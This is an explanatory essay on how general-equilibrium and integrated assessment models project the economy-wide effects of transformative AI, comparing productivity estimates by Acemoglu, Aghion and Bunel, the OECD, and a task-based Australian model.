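# Projecting the economy-wide effects of transformative AI with general-equilibrium and integrated assessment models

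## What these models are and what they are asked to project

Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models and integrated assessment models are numerical models that economists use to estimate how a large change spreads through an economy. A CGE model describes many industries, the households that work for them and buy from them, and usually a government, and it solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. An integrated assessment model joins an economic growth model to a model of another system, most often the climate, so that each affects the other. Governments have long used CGE models to estimate who gains and loses from a tariff cut, and the United States has used an integrated assessment model to estimate the damage from carbon emissions in dollars. Economists now apply both kinds of model to artificial intelligence.

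These models are asked to project the effects of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people are paid for. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises scenarios that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh. Under business as usual, US output grows by about a fifth in twenty years. With transformative AI, it grows more than tenfold, or roughly 12% a year on average, while wages collapse. Most of the difference between the two scenarios arises outside the firms that first adopt the technology.

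### One firm and its surroundings

An imaginary insurer employs 1,000 claims staff at $60,000 a year each. It replaces 300 of them with an AI system that costs $5 million a year to run. Its wage bill falls by $18 million, so it saves $13 million a year. This saving is the first-order effect, meaning the direct effect of a change where it occurs, and an accountant could calculate it from the insurer's own books.

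Second-order effects are the changes elsewhere in the economy as prices, wages, spending and investment respond. If rival insurers buy the same system, competition forces premiums down, and customers get most of the $13 million and spend it on something else. If the rivals cannot copy it, the insurer undercuts them and their shares lose value. The 300 former employees spend less while they look for work, and when they find it, the added competition for those jobs lowers wages there. The AI supplier needs chips and electricity. One insurer makes no difference to the price of either, but a hundred thousand firms doing the same thing could raise the power bill of a steelworks that has never used AI. Borrowing on that scale to build data centres also pushes up interest rates, which affect mortgages and the price of every share and bond.

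The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, depends on facts that are not in the insurer's books. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same openings as people. AI's entry adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when buyers respond little to lower prices, and almost nothing when they respond strongly, because product demand determines how many openings exist. The effects also depend on the kind of firm. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI can displace people smoothly inside firms that mix them with machines, but where firms are already all-human or all-machine, a further improvement in AI can abruptly eliminate the all-human ones. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models AI as something people have to produce, so some workers move into producing it, which also shifts wages.

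A partial equilibrium analysis follows one market and holds the others constant. Burfisher's *Introduction to Computable General Equilibrium Models* begins with a three-equation model of the bicycle market. Supply is −4c + 2P and demand is 2Y − 2P, where P is the price of a bicycle, c the unit cost of inputs and Y consumers' income. Setting supply equal to demand gives P = c + Y/2 and sales of Y − 2c. If c is 4 and Y is 10, the price is 9 and sales are 2 bicycles. If AI cuts the input cost to 3, the price falls to 8 and sales double to 4.

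But suppose the same AI has cut pay across the economy, so that Y is 8. Then the price is 7 and sales are back at 2. Income could just as well have risen, and the bicycle model cannot be used to predict which, because c and Y are set outside it. A general equilibrium analysis calculates incomes and input costs too, by letting all markets adjust together until supply equals demand in each.

### Inside a CGE model

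A CGE model starts from a table of one year's payments, the social accounting matrix. Sue Wing (2004), in *Computable General Equilibrium Models and Their Use in Economy-Wide Policy Analysis*, derives the rest of the model from it. Every industry, input and type of buyer has both a row and a column, and each cell holds the payment from the column's account to the row's. Here is a toy version with made-up figures, in billions of dollars:

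| Received by (row), paid by (column) | Office services | Goods | Labour | Capital | Households | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office services | – | 20 | – | – | 80 | 100 |
| Goods | 10 | – | – | – | 90 | 100 |
| Labour | 60 | 40 | – | – | – | 100 |
| Capital | 30 | 40 | – | – | – | 70 |
| Households | – | – | 100 | 70 | – | 170 |
| Total paid | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 170 | |

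Each row total equals the matching column total, since one party's spending is another's income. Real tables also have accounts for government, saving and foreign trade. In many models, the government does little more than collect taxes and pass the money on. Many modellers use the Global Trade Analysis Project's database, one release of which covers 134 countries or regions and 57 industries.

The modeller then specifies how firms and households behave. Firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs for what they produce, and households buy what they most want within their income. These choices must satisfy three conditions. Market clearing means buyers purchase exactly what sellers supply, including every hour of labour on offer. Zero profit means the price of each product just covers its costs, including the normal return to capital. Income balance means households spend or save all they earn.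 A computer searches for the prices, output levels and income that satisfy all three conditions at once.

The standard model contains no money. It solves only for prices relative to one good, which serves as the unit of account. Korinek points out that AI cannot make everything cheaper relative to everything else. Computers, robots and human labour may fall in relative price while energy, food and housing rise.

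Calibration means choosing the model's parameters so that it reproduces observed data, instead of estimating them statistically. In the simplest procedure, as Sue Wing describes it, the modeller sets every price in the base year to one, so that each money flow in the table can also be read as a quantity. With the common Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input is raised to a fixed power, the powers are then the inputs' cost shares. For office services above, they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for goods. The model reproduces the original table when run with these numbers, which confirms that the arithmetic is right but doesn't test whether the model can predict anything.

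The table cannot supply the elasticities. An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, as a ratio of percentage changes. The most important one here is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or firms switch between two things when their relative price changes. If it is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of labour cuts its use relative to the alternative by about 2%. If it is below 1, the two things are complements. Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity at 1, so labour's share of an industry's costs stays at 60% whatever happens to wages, which is awkward in a model of automation. Any other value has to come from outside the table, because there are more parameters than equations to determine them. Sue Wing says that modellers assume these values, and that estimating them statistically requires a series of yearly tables that often does not exist.

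That assumption can determine whether a model projects rising or falling wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits the wage response to a 1% increase in AI into a productivity effect, (1 − α)s, and a displacement effect, ρs. Here α is the income share of ordinary capital, s is AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and AI, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. The wage rises if 1 − α exceeds ρ. With α at the conventional 0.3, this requires σ to be below about 3.3, so changing σ from 3 to 4 turns a projected wage increase into a decrease, even though both values fit the base-year table equally well.

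Closure is the modeller's choice of which variables the model solves for and which are held fixed. The modeller has to choose because these models have more variables than equations. The first CGE model, which the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen published in 1960, had 132 variables and 86 equations, so he had to set the other 46 variables from outside the model. Dixon and Rimmer (2010), in *Johansen's Contribution to CGE Modelling*, describe how the builders of a later Australian model, ORANI, made closure a setting that the user could change. To estimate the effects of a tariff cut after about two years, the builders fixed each industry's capital and let rates of return move, and for the long run they did the reverse. They also often fixed the average real wage in the short run and total employment in the long run, letting the other move.

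The choice between fixing employment and fixing the wage determines much of what a model can show about the insurer's 300 clerks. If employment is fixed, all of them find other jobs and only wages adjust, whereas if the wage is fixed, some of them stay out of work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) fixes employment, and explains that "displacement" in its model therefore means tasks moving to capital, not a fall in headcounts. It also assumes a small open economy that rents capital at a world rate, which domestic technology does not affect. Both assumptions are reasonable for a study of public budgets, but they rule out any effect of AI on unemployment or the cost of capital. A reader who missed them could mistake the absence of either effect for a finding.

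### From Walras to trade policy

The theory behind these models dates to 1874, when Léon Walras described an economy of interlocking markets and a trial-and-error process by which prices might reach equilibrium. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in 1954, and Lionel McKenzie in 1959, carefully defined a competitive equilibrium and proved that one exists under certain conditions. Their proofs did not show how to find it, but in 1967 Herbert Scarf of Yale supplied an algorithm guaranteed to come as close to an equilibrium as the user likes. His students used it to analyse taxes and trade.

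Johansen had used a cruder method, approximating his model of Norway with linear equations and solving it by inverting a matrix. His results show how a CGE model differs from Wassily Leontief's older input-output model, which traces who supplies whom but leaves out limits on labour and capital. In an input-output model, extra demand for one industry benefits all its suppliers and harms nobody. Johansen mostly found the opposite, because an expanding industry draws labour and capital away from the others. An input-output study of today's data-centre boom would therefore find gains all along the supply chain, while a CGE study would also count the electricians and capital that other industries lose to it.

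According to Dixon and Rimmer, Johansen's style of modelling became established in Australia and spread from there. In 1975 the Australian government set up a project to build a policy framework covering the macroeconomy, demography and industries, and its industry work focused on measuring the effects of trade policy. By 2010 the Global Trade Analysis Project's network had 7,500 practitioners in 150 countries. Kehoe, Srinivasan and Whalley write in *Frontiers in Applied General Equilibrium Modeling* that modellers provided estimates before the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Uruguay Round of world trade talks.

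Their account also notes that an economy may have more than one equilibrium. Most applied modellers assume there is only one. Those who check usually start the algorithm from several positions and see whether it reaches the same solution each time. Sue Wing found that the reported cases of several equilibria come from models with increasing returns to scale, where larger producers have lower unit costs. Software is an obvious example, because it costs a lot to write and little to copy, so the assumption of a single equilibrium deserves more scrutiny in models of AI than it has had in models of tariffs.

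### Integrated assessment: the DICE model

A standard CGE model is static and compares the economy with and without a change. William Nordhaus pioneered a type of model that represents climate change as unfolding over a century or more and as partly caused by the economy. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) defines integrated assessment models as approaches that combine knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. Its example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus first developed around 1990. According to Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), DICE is now the most widely used climate model of its kind.

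DICE treats the world as one economy producing one good, and advances in five-year steps. Each step begins with output:

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs combined. Λ is the fraction of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the fraction lost to warming. Production causes emissions, except for the share the world pays to avoid. Emissions accumulate in the atmosphere and raise the temperature after a delay. A damage function, whose form economists still dispute, converts the temperature into Ω, which lowers the output available in later steps. The remaining output goes to consumption or to investment, which adds to K.

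An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses the whole path of investment and emission cuts to maximise welfare, the sum over all periods of people's satisfaction from consumption, with later periods counting for less. Barrage and Nordhaus say this optimisation can be read either as a simulation of competitive markets or as a way to rank policies by how good their results are. Treating a DICE-style projection of AI as a forecast relies on the first reading, which assumes that households and firms already know how the technology will turn out.

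For AI, investment buys computing power, which extends the range of tasks that AI can automate. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment. Unlike the climate loop, which slows growth, this loop increases it. GATE, a model discussed in a later section, is built around the AI loop.

The planner's trade-off between consuming now and investing for later also yields a formula for interest rates, the Ramsey rule:

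r = δ + ηg

Here r is the interest or discount rate, the yearly return that makes people willing to wait. δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount future satisfaction just because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much better off next year have little reason to save for it, so they need a high return to do so. With δ = 1% and η = 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 15% gives 16%.

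A payment of $1 million due in twenty years is worth about $554,000 today at a discount rate of 3%, but only about $51,000 at 16%. The 2023 draft of DICE uses the same 1% for impatience but sets η at 1.5. Barrage and Nordhaus chose these values to match observed interest rates and returns on capital. With them, the discount rate at 15% growth rises to 23.5%. No advanced economy has grown close to that fast for decades, so we can't use market data to test whether the rule still holds at such growth rates.

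### How anyone would know

Which second-order effects of transformative AI can models like these project credibly, and how would one know? Doubts about the models predate their use on AI. Critics call CGE models a "black box", so large that even the modellers cannot always explain a result. Sue Wing grants this "a kernel of truth" but replies that the underlying algebra is simple at any size. That is fair, but a badly chosen elasticity still gives a bad answer. On the climate side, Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that flaws in integrated assessment models make them nearly useless for policy analysis. In *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024) reply that richer data, closer links to natural science and better solution methods have since weakened that criticism. They accept that the results often depend heavily on the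 parameters and functional forms that modellers assume.

UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, says a calibrated model is "never confronted with the data", so it undergoes no formal statistical test. Its projections can still be compared with what happened. Johansen did this for Norway from 1948 to 1953. His model got the growth of farm output about right but overstated the growth of farm employment, so he looked for reasons people were leaving farming that his equations had omitted. Kehoe and colleagues regard such checks as essential if governments are to rely on these models, but explain that the results are hard to interpret because a projection depends on everything the modeller set outside the model. When it misses, the cause may be the model, a policy that governments carried out differently from the plan, or some other change the modeller left out.

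## Turning AI capability into a number a model can use

The most important external input to a model of AI is the shock, meaning the change whose effects the model calculates. In a trade model, the shock might be a tariff cut from 10% to 5%, which is already expressed in numbers. Modellers must first convert an AI capability, such as drafting contracts, into a quantity that the equations contain, like an industry's productivity or the share of tasks that machines perform. Economists who read much the same evidence have arrived at numbers that differ by a factor of ten.

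### Four ways to write the shock

Most published estimates start from exposure scores. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and called a task exposed if a 2023 large language model could at least halve the time it takes. Modellers multiply the share of exposed tasks by the time saving found in experiments. This method covers every occupation, and critics can check and replace each factor separately. Its weakness is that it applies savings measured on a few tasks, mostly coding, writing and customer service, to all the others.

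Other modellers raise productivity industry by industry. A CGE model already has a productivity parameter for each industry, so this needs no new equations, and uneven gains then change relative prices and trade. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, work this way. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, calculate each industry's gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years as:

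gain = saving on an exposed task × share of tasks exposed × rise in adoption

The OECD projections use a saving of 30% everywhere. Exposure to 2023 models averages 48% in finance and ranges from about 10% to 20% in construction, depending on the country. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI in their core business, and is assumed to follow the path of an earlier technology. Ten years after each became easy to use, electricity had reached 23% of US firms, computers and the internet 40%, and mobile phones 60% of individuals. If adoption rises by 40 percentage points, finance gains 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or 5.8%, while a construction industry with 15% exposure gains 1.8%. The projected gains range from about 1% in farming to more than 10% in IT and professional services. But such a gain raises the output of both workers and capital, so it does not by itself represent AI replacing one with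 the other.

A modeller who cares about machines replacing workers can instead enter a fall in labour's share of income. The main version of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* combines tasks in Cobb-Douglas form, so labour's share of an industry's costs is one minus the share of tasks that capital performs. If automation goes from 40% to 45% of tasks, labour's share falls from 60% to 55%. Statistical offices publish labour shares, so the modeller can compare the assumed fall with data. But with any other elasticity of substitution between tasks, labour's share also depends on wages and the cost of capital, so it could fall because machines became cheaper, even if no new tasks were automated.

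A fall in the labour share also doesn't determine how much productivity rises. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that, under gradual automation, firms hand a task to machines once machines and workers cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because productivity on the task then grows as fast as the machines improve. The modeller therefore needs a second number, for productivity. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a single automation index that raises productivity at one fixed rate and removes paid low-skill work at another. Whether low-skilled households gain then depends heavily on the ratio of those two assumed rates.

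The remaining approach, used in GATE, makes the automated share of tasks rise with the computing power that AI developers use. This lets the economy pay for better AI, but modelers must guess how much computing power each task needs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models the shock as rising productivity in the industry that makes AI, which has no effect until AI becomes cheap enough to compete with workers.

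### Hulten's theorem

To get from tasks or industries to the whole economy, most of the estimates below rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

Δ ln Y = Σᵢ (pᵢyᵢ / GDP) × Δ ln Aᵢ

Y is the economy's output from a fixed amount of labour and capital, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and pᵢyᵢ is that industry's total sales, including sales to other firms. For small changes, Δ ln is the percentage change. The weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP.

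In the toy economy of the previous section, the office services industry sells $100 billion and GDP is $170 billion, so the industry's weight is 0.59. If it becomes 1% more productive, it can supply $1 billion more from the same inputs, and GDP rises by 0.59%. The goods industry has the same weight, so the two weights sum to 1.18. The sum exceeds one because a productivity gain in either industry also lowers the other's costs.

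For tasks, the theorem gives the economy-wide gain as the share of GDP that the affected tasks account for, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For the insurer that replaced 300 clerks and saved $13 million a year, that gain is $13 million a year. In a competitive economy, a worker or a machine adds about as much value in one firm as in the next, so moving a few of them between firms doesn't change total output. Changes in prices and wages affect who receives the gain but, to a first approximation, not its size.

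That reasoning holds only with small shocks, competitive markets and full employment. The theorem's $18 million gain from the clerks' time depends on their producing $18 million of something else. If they stay idle, the country gets the same claims service as before and is worse off by the $5 million it costs to run the AI. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that the theorem also generally fails where firms pay a cost for borrowing and have only partial information, and an industry with tiny sales can then have a large effect on welfare.

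### Acemoglu's 0.66%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used the task version of the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years.

Acemoglu starts with the 19.9% of GDP that is exposed to AI according to Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Firms will not automate all of it, because building and running a system can cost more than the labour it saves. To estimate the profitable share, he uses Svanberg and colleagues' finding that US firms would gain from adopting computer vision in 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP.

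For the saving on those tasks, he averages two experiments. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, which gives 27%. That is a saving on labour, and labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on total cost is about 14%. The result is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% in ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. An earlier draft put labour's share of task costs at 0.57 and arrived at 0.71%, which is still cited. Acemoglu thinks even the published estimate may be too high, because the experiments behind it tested tasks that AI learns easily. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53%.

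### How Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of economy exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Part of that where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | about 53% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

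(The 53% is the share that Acemoglu's published result implies.)

Of Aghion and Bunel's changes, exposure contributes most to the gap and is the least secure. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who scored the abilities that jobs require instead of individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this figure is not a share of GDP, but assume that the GDP share is similar. They also take a saving from experiments on coding, writing and customer support, where researchers had good reason to expect AI to help, and apply it to this much larger part of the economy.

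Their case on profitability is much stronger. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% is based on prices at the time, so using it for a ten-year projection assumes that AI will get no cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, as Aghion and Bunel assume from the trend in computing costs, the share rises to about 50% in ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. The OECD economists cite evidence that the price of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% over two years, or 55% a year. Firms also pay for data, integration and staff, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall as quickly, but 23% is still hard to defend for 2034.

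The difference in labour savings comes mostly from one experiment, in which programmers using an AI coding tool saved 56% of their time. Acemoglu leaves it out because the task was too narrow, while Aghion and Bunel include it. Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's other three factors gives a gain of 2.3%, which seems a more defensible reading of this evidence than either paper's headline estimate.

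Their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when every factor is set to its low or high end. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s, it adds 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, it adds 1.3. The OECD's estimates mostly fall between Acemoglu's and these. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put the US gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year. Their later version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 65 American industries and raises the upper end to 0.9.

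The OECD figures exceed Acemoglu's partly because Acemoglu multiplies the time saving by labour's share of costs and the OECD economists don't. They count the whole 30% time saving as a gain in TFP, on the grounds that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. With a labour share of 0.57, that choice alone makes the result 1.75 times as large.

### What exposure scores leave out

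The scores describe the AI of 2023. To allow for progress, the OECD economists use a second set of scores, which counts a task as exposed if extra software built around a 2023 model could speed it up. This raises the share of exposed tasks from 20–40%, depending on the country, to 30–60%. The second set is still based on a 2023 model, and *AI Meets Trade* also leaves out robots.

A score based on time doesn't measure quality. An AI system that finds a tumour no radiologist would have seen saves no time on an existing task, but it might be worth more than all the time saved on emails. Some of the experiments found that work got better as well as faster, but the time figures don't include the gains in quality. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, cautions that its own estimate excludes changes in quality and new products.

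New tasks are missing because the scorers worked through a list of what people already do. Acemoglu's theory includes them as one of four ways AI can affect production, but his estimate does not. He adds that some new tasks, such as running manipulative algorithms, could raise measured output while making people worse off.

Faster research is probably the largest omission. Automating a given set of tasks raises productivity once, and growth then returns to its old rate. If AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, growth can stay higher. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that they leave this effect out. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek tried to include it in 2023, and Cunningham (2025) explains their arithmetic in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that those workers account for 60% of the economy, which gives a one-off gain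 of 18%. With another percentage point of growth a year from faster innovation, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of 33% without AI. The extra point is an assumption that we can't check with the experiments on writing and coding.

### From faster tasks to firm output

Saved time raises output only if the firm uses it to produce more. Workers may instead take longer breaks, or the firm may sell no more than before and keep the cost savings as profit. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes in *AI Productivity and Labor* that Penn Wharton's projection depends on whether lower costs lead to more output or merely change who collects the income.

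Evidence from firms is still thin. Lennox and Dixon, whose Australian task model the next section covers, review it in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI raised productivity in European firms by 4% on average, with no significant effect on employment in the short run. Humlum and Vestergaard found only small effects on employment and earnings in highly exposed occupations.

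The European firms' 4% gain is smaller than the OECD formula predicts for a firm that uses AI on every exposed task. The formula puts that firm's gain at 30% times the share of its tasks that are exposed, which is 6% if a fifth are exposed and 12% if two fifths are. Either the 30% is too high outside experiments, or the European firms were using AI for only part of what it could do. The second explanation must account for some of the gap, since few firms have yet moved AI beyond pilot projects. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI for something, but only about 3% used it in their core business.

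The firm evidence is at least recent, unlike the task evidence. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) lists seven experiments that supply most of the savings in this literature, all run between 2020 and 2023. Participants used chatbots and coding assistants, and none of the experiments tested an AI agent that carries out a job by itself. A projection for 2035 that uses a 27% or 30% saving is therefore based on products that firms have already replaced.

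### Why the theorem fails for transformative AI

The same appendix contains a warning against equating time savings with productivity gains. A worker who needs 40% less time per task completes 67% more tasks per hour, because 1/0.6 is 1.67. Acemoglu treats a 40% time saving as a 40% productivity gain, as do Aghion and Bunel. The two measures are almost equal for a saving of 2%, but the large gap at 40% is a sign that the change is too big for a formula designed for small ones.

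The bigger problem is that the weights move. Hulten's theorem uses each industry's share of spending before the shock, and a large shock changes those shares. The appendix has a simple model in which labour is the only input and can move freely between industries. Suppose that an industry with 20% of spending becomes 1.1, 10 or 1,000 times as productive. In that model, total output rises by:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.1 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
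|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 34% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 58% | 298% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 180% | about 20,000% |

For the small shock, the elasticity hardly matters, which is why Hulten's theorem is useful. With an elasticity of 1, spending shares never change, so the middle row matches the result of applying the original 20% weight to a shock of any size. At 0.5, the industry's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, falling to 7% after a tenfold productivity improvement, and even infinite productivity would raise total output by only 56%. At 2, the share rises to 71% after the same tenfold improvement. The task version multiplies the share by the cost saving. A tenfold improvement is a 90% cost saving, so this gives an output gain of 18%, which is too low even if buyers cannot substitute at all.

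Shifting shares have also mattered in the past. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) calculated that allowing for them almost triples the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks, because oil was hard to replace. They also estimated that the growing weight of slow-improving industries, known as the Baumol effect, reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

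For moderate AI gains, the OECD economists find that this drag stays small if buyers substitute easily or if labour and capital can move. Their appendix shows that, in their model, letting workers leave the fast-improving industries always raises total productivity, even though keeping them there might seem better for growth. If the workers stayed, those industries' prices would have to fall much further for anyone to buy the extra output.

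Transformative AI also undermines the theorem's other conditions. If AI does most paid work, modellers can no longer safely assume that displaced workers will produce as much elsewhere. And if one company controls the best AI, it can charge well above cost, which slows adoption and violates the assumption of competitive markets. A modeller of such an economy has to specify the elasticities and solve the whole system, because fixed weights are not adequate.

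### Checking a stated shock

The unit is the first thing to check in an estimate because it is the easiest to get wrong. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a ten-year total, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 is a yearly rate, so the two estimates disagree despite looking alike. The OECD gives the same projection as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity, which is higher because firms invest more when productivity rises. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) also uses labour productivity, reporting 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and Britain.

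Multiplying the factors out and tracing each one to its source is also useful. Cunningham's comparison of forecasts shows that Acemoglu's estimate, an International Monetary Fund study of Europe and Penn Wharton's projection all use the same 23% figure, which comes from work on computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Their agreement that the gains are modest is therefore partly a result of this shared figure.

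The baseline also affects how these estimates can be used. Filippucci and colleagues warn against adding their estimated gains to existing growth forecasts, which already assume some technological progress. *AI Meets Trade* counts only the gains from adoption still to come, whereas most earlier papers counted the total, so its estimates are not directly comparable with theirs.

If the shock is large, a modeller should report results for one elasticity below 1 and one above it. The shock must also suit the model it is entered into. An economy-wide gain from Hulten's theorem already includes the savings that industries pass on to one another, and a CGE model calculates those savings itself. A modeller who enters a 1% economy-wide gain as 1% for every industry will therefore count those savings twice, and GDP in the toy economy would rise by 1.18% instead of 1%.

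## Running the shock through a CGE model

Once the modeller has expressed the shock in numbers, a computer solves the model twice, first without AI and then with the AI parameters changed. The projection is the difference between the two solutions. It depends on the shock, but also on the elasticities and the closure, whose influence is easiest to see in an economy small enough to solve by hand.

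### A two-sector economy

An imaginary economy has 100 workers and two industries, office services and goods. Labour is the only input, and one worker makes one unit of either product. Workers can change industry freely, so both industries pay the same wage. Households spend half their income on each product, so each industry employs 50 workers. AI then doubles what an office worker can produce.

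Each unit of office services now takes half as much labour, so competition halves its price. The rest depends on how buyers respond. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two products, the office industry's share of spending becomes

s = A^(σ−1) / (A^(σ−1) + 1)

where A is office productivity relative to its old level, here 2. All revenue goes to wages, so s is also the industry's share of jobs. Real income, meaning what people can buy with their wages, rises by the factor

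[(A^(σ−1) + 1) / 2]^(1/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of exactly 1, this factor becomes the square root of A.

| Elasticity of substitution | Office share of jobs | Office output | Goods output | Real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | +66% | +17% | +37% |
| 1 | 50% | +100% | 0% | +41% |
| 2 | 67% | +167% | −33% | +50% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, about 9 of the 50 office workers move to goods production. With an elasticity of 2, buyers want so much more of the cheaper services that 17 people move from goods production to office work. Jobs leave the industry that AI improves when the elasticity is below 1 and move into it when the elasticity is above 1, so the modeller's choice of elasticity sets the direction before the model is run.

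Large models have no such simple formulas. Many CGE programs, including the one behind the Australian model below, follow Johansen and solve linear approximations. A single linear step is very inaccurate for a shock as large as a doubling. With an elasticity of 2, it puts the office share of jobs at 75% instead of 67%. Splitting the doubling into two steps gives 70%, and more steps bring the result as close to 67% as the modeller wants. Modellers can easily check the accuracy by running the model again with twice as many steps and seeing whether the results change.

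### Letting firms choose how to do each task

In the two-sector economy, AI only makes office workers faster, but AI could also replace them, so a model needs a rule for which happens on each task. Lennox and Dixon, of Victoria University in Melbourne, let firms choose based on cost. Their model of Australia has 45 industries and 97 occupations, and its baseline projects 2019 data to 2050 without generative AI.

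A firm can give each task to a worker alone, to a worker who uses AI (augmentation), or to equipment running AI with no worker (automation). Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs $40. AI assistance adds $2 an hour and makes the worker 1.5 times as fast, while a machine costs $30 an hour, including its AI, and does 0.9 times as much as an unaided worker. The work an unaided worker does in an hour then costs $40 unaided, about $28 augmented and about $33 automated, so the firm chooses augmentation. If demand elsewhere raises the wage to $50, the augmented cost rises to about $35 and the machine becomes the cheapest option. Wages, which the model calculates, can therefore change how much firms automate.

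Nobody has measured these speed-ups for every task. Lennox and Dixon treat them as random draws from Fréchet distributions, which produce many modest values and a few very large ones. The chance that a draw is no larger than x is exp(−(κ/x)^α). The scale κ sets the general level, and a smaller α makes very large values more common. The two draws for a task are correlated, because tasks on which AI helps a worker a lot tend to be ones it can also do alone. The parameter θ sets the strength of this correlation.

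The scale comes from exposure scores. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, used language models to rate how far AI could assist with each task and, separately, how far it could do the task with minimal human input. Weighted by employment, the scores average 64% for augmentation and 38% for automation. Leaving aside the cost of the AI and any change in prices, the share of an occupation's tasks that stays with unaided workers is

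exp(−(G^θ + U^θ)^(1/θ))

where G is −ln(1 − augmentation score) and U is −ln(1 − automation score). The other tasks divide between augmentation and automation in the ratio G^θ to U^θ. Lennox and Dixon set θ at 2.5. An occupation with average scores then has 34% of its tasks unaided, 57% augmented and 9% automated. AI could take over 38% of the tasks if automation were the only way to use it, but on most of them a worker with AI is cheaper still. In the full model, which adds the cost of AI and lets prices adjust, the economy-wide figures are 44.2%, 46.7% and 9.1%.

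This structure suits the chatbots and assistants that the scores describe, but it fits transformative AI poorly. If both scores rose to 95%, the formula would have firms using AI on 98% of tasks but automating only half of those. It treats a person using AI as just as competitive as AI working alone, however capable the AI becomes. To model transformative AI, a modeller would have to raise the automation scores much further than the augmentation scores, or remove the competition between automation and augmentation.

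### Why output rises more than consumption

In Lennox and Dixon's main simulation, real GDP is 29.8% higher in the long run, which they take to be roughly two decades. That is about 1.3% a year over twenty years. Consumption, their measure of welfare, rises by only 16.2%.

Higher productivity on tasks directly contributes 10.1 points of the GDP gain, and extra capital contributes the other 19.7. Higher productivity raises the return on investment, and because Lennox and Dixon fix the long-run rate of return, investors add capital until the return is back where it started. In a simple economy with Cobb-Douglas production and a 40% capital share, a 10% productivity gain therefore raises output by 17%, because 1.1 to the power 1/0.6 is 1.17. The Australian figure is larger partly because automation needs new equipment, which contributes 6.1 points. AI also raises wages relative to equipment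 prices, which leads firms to use even more capital.

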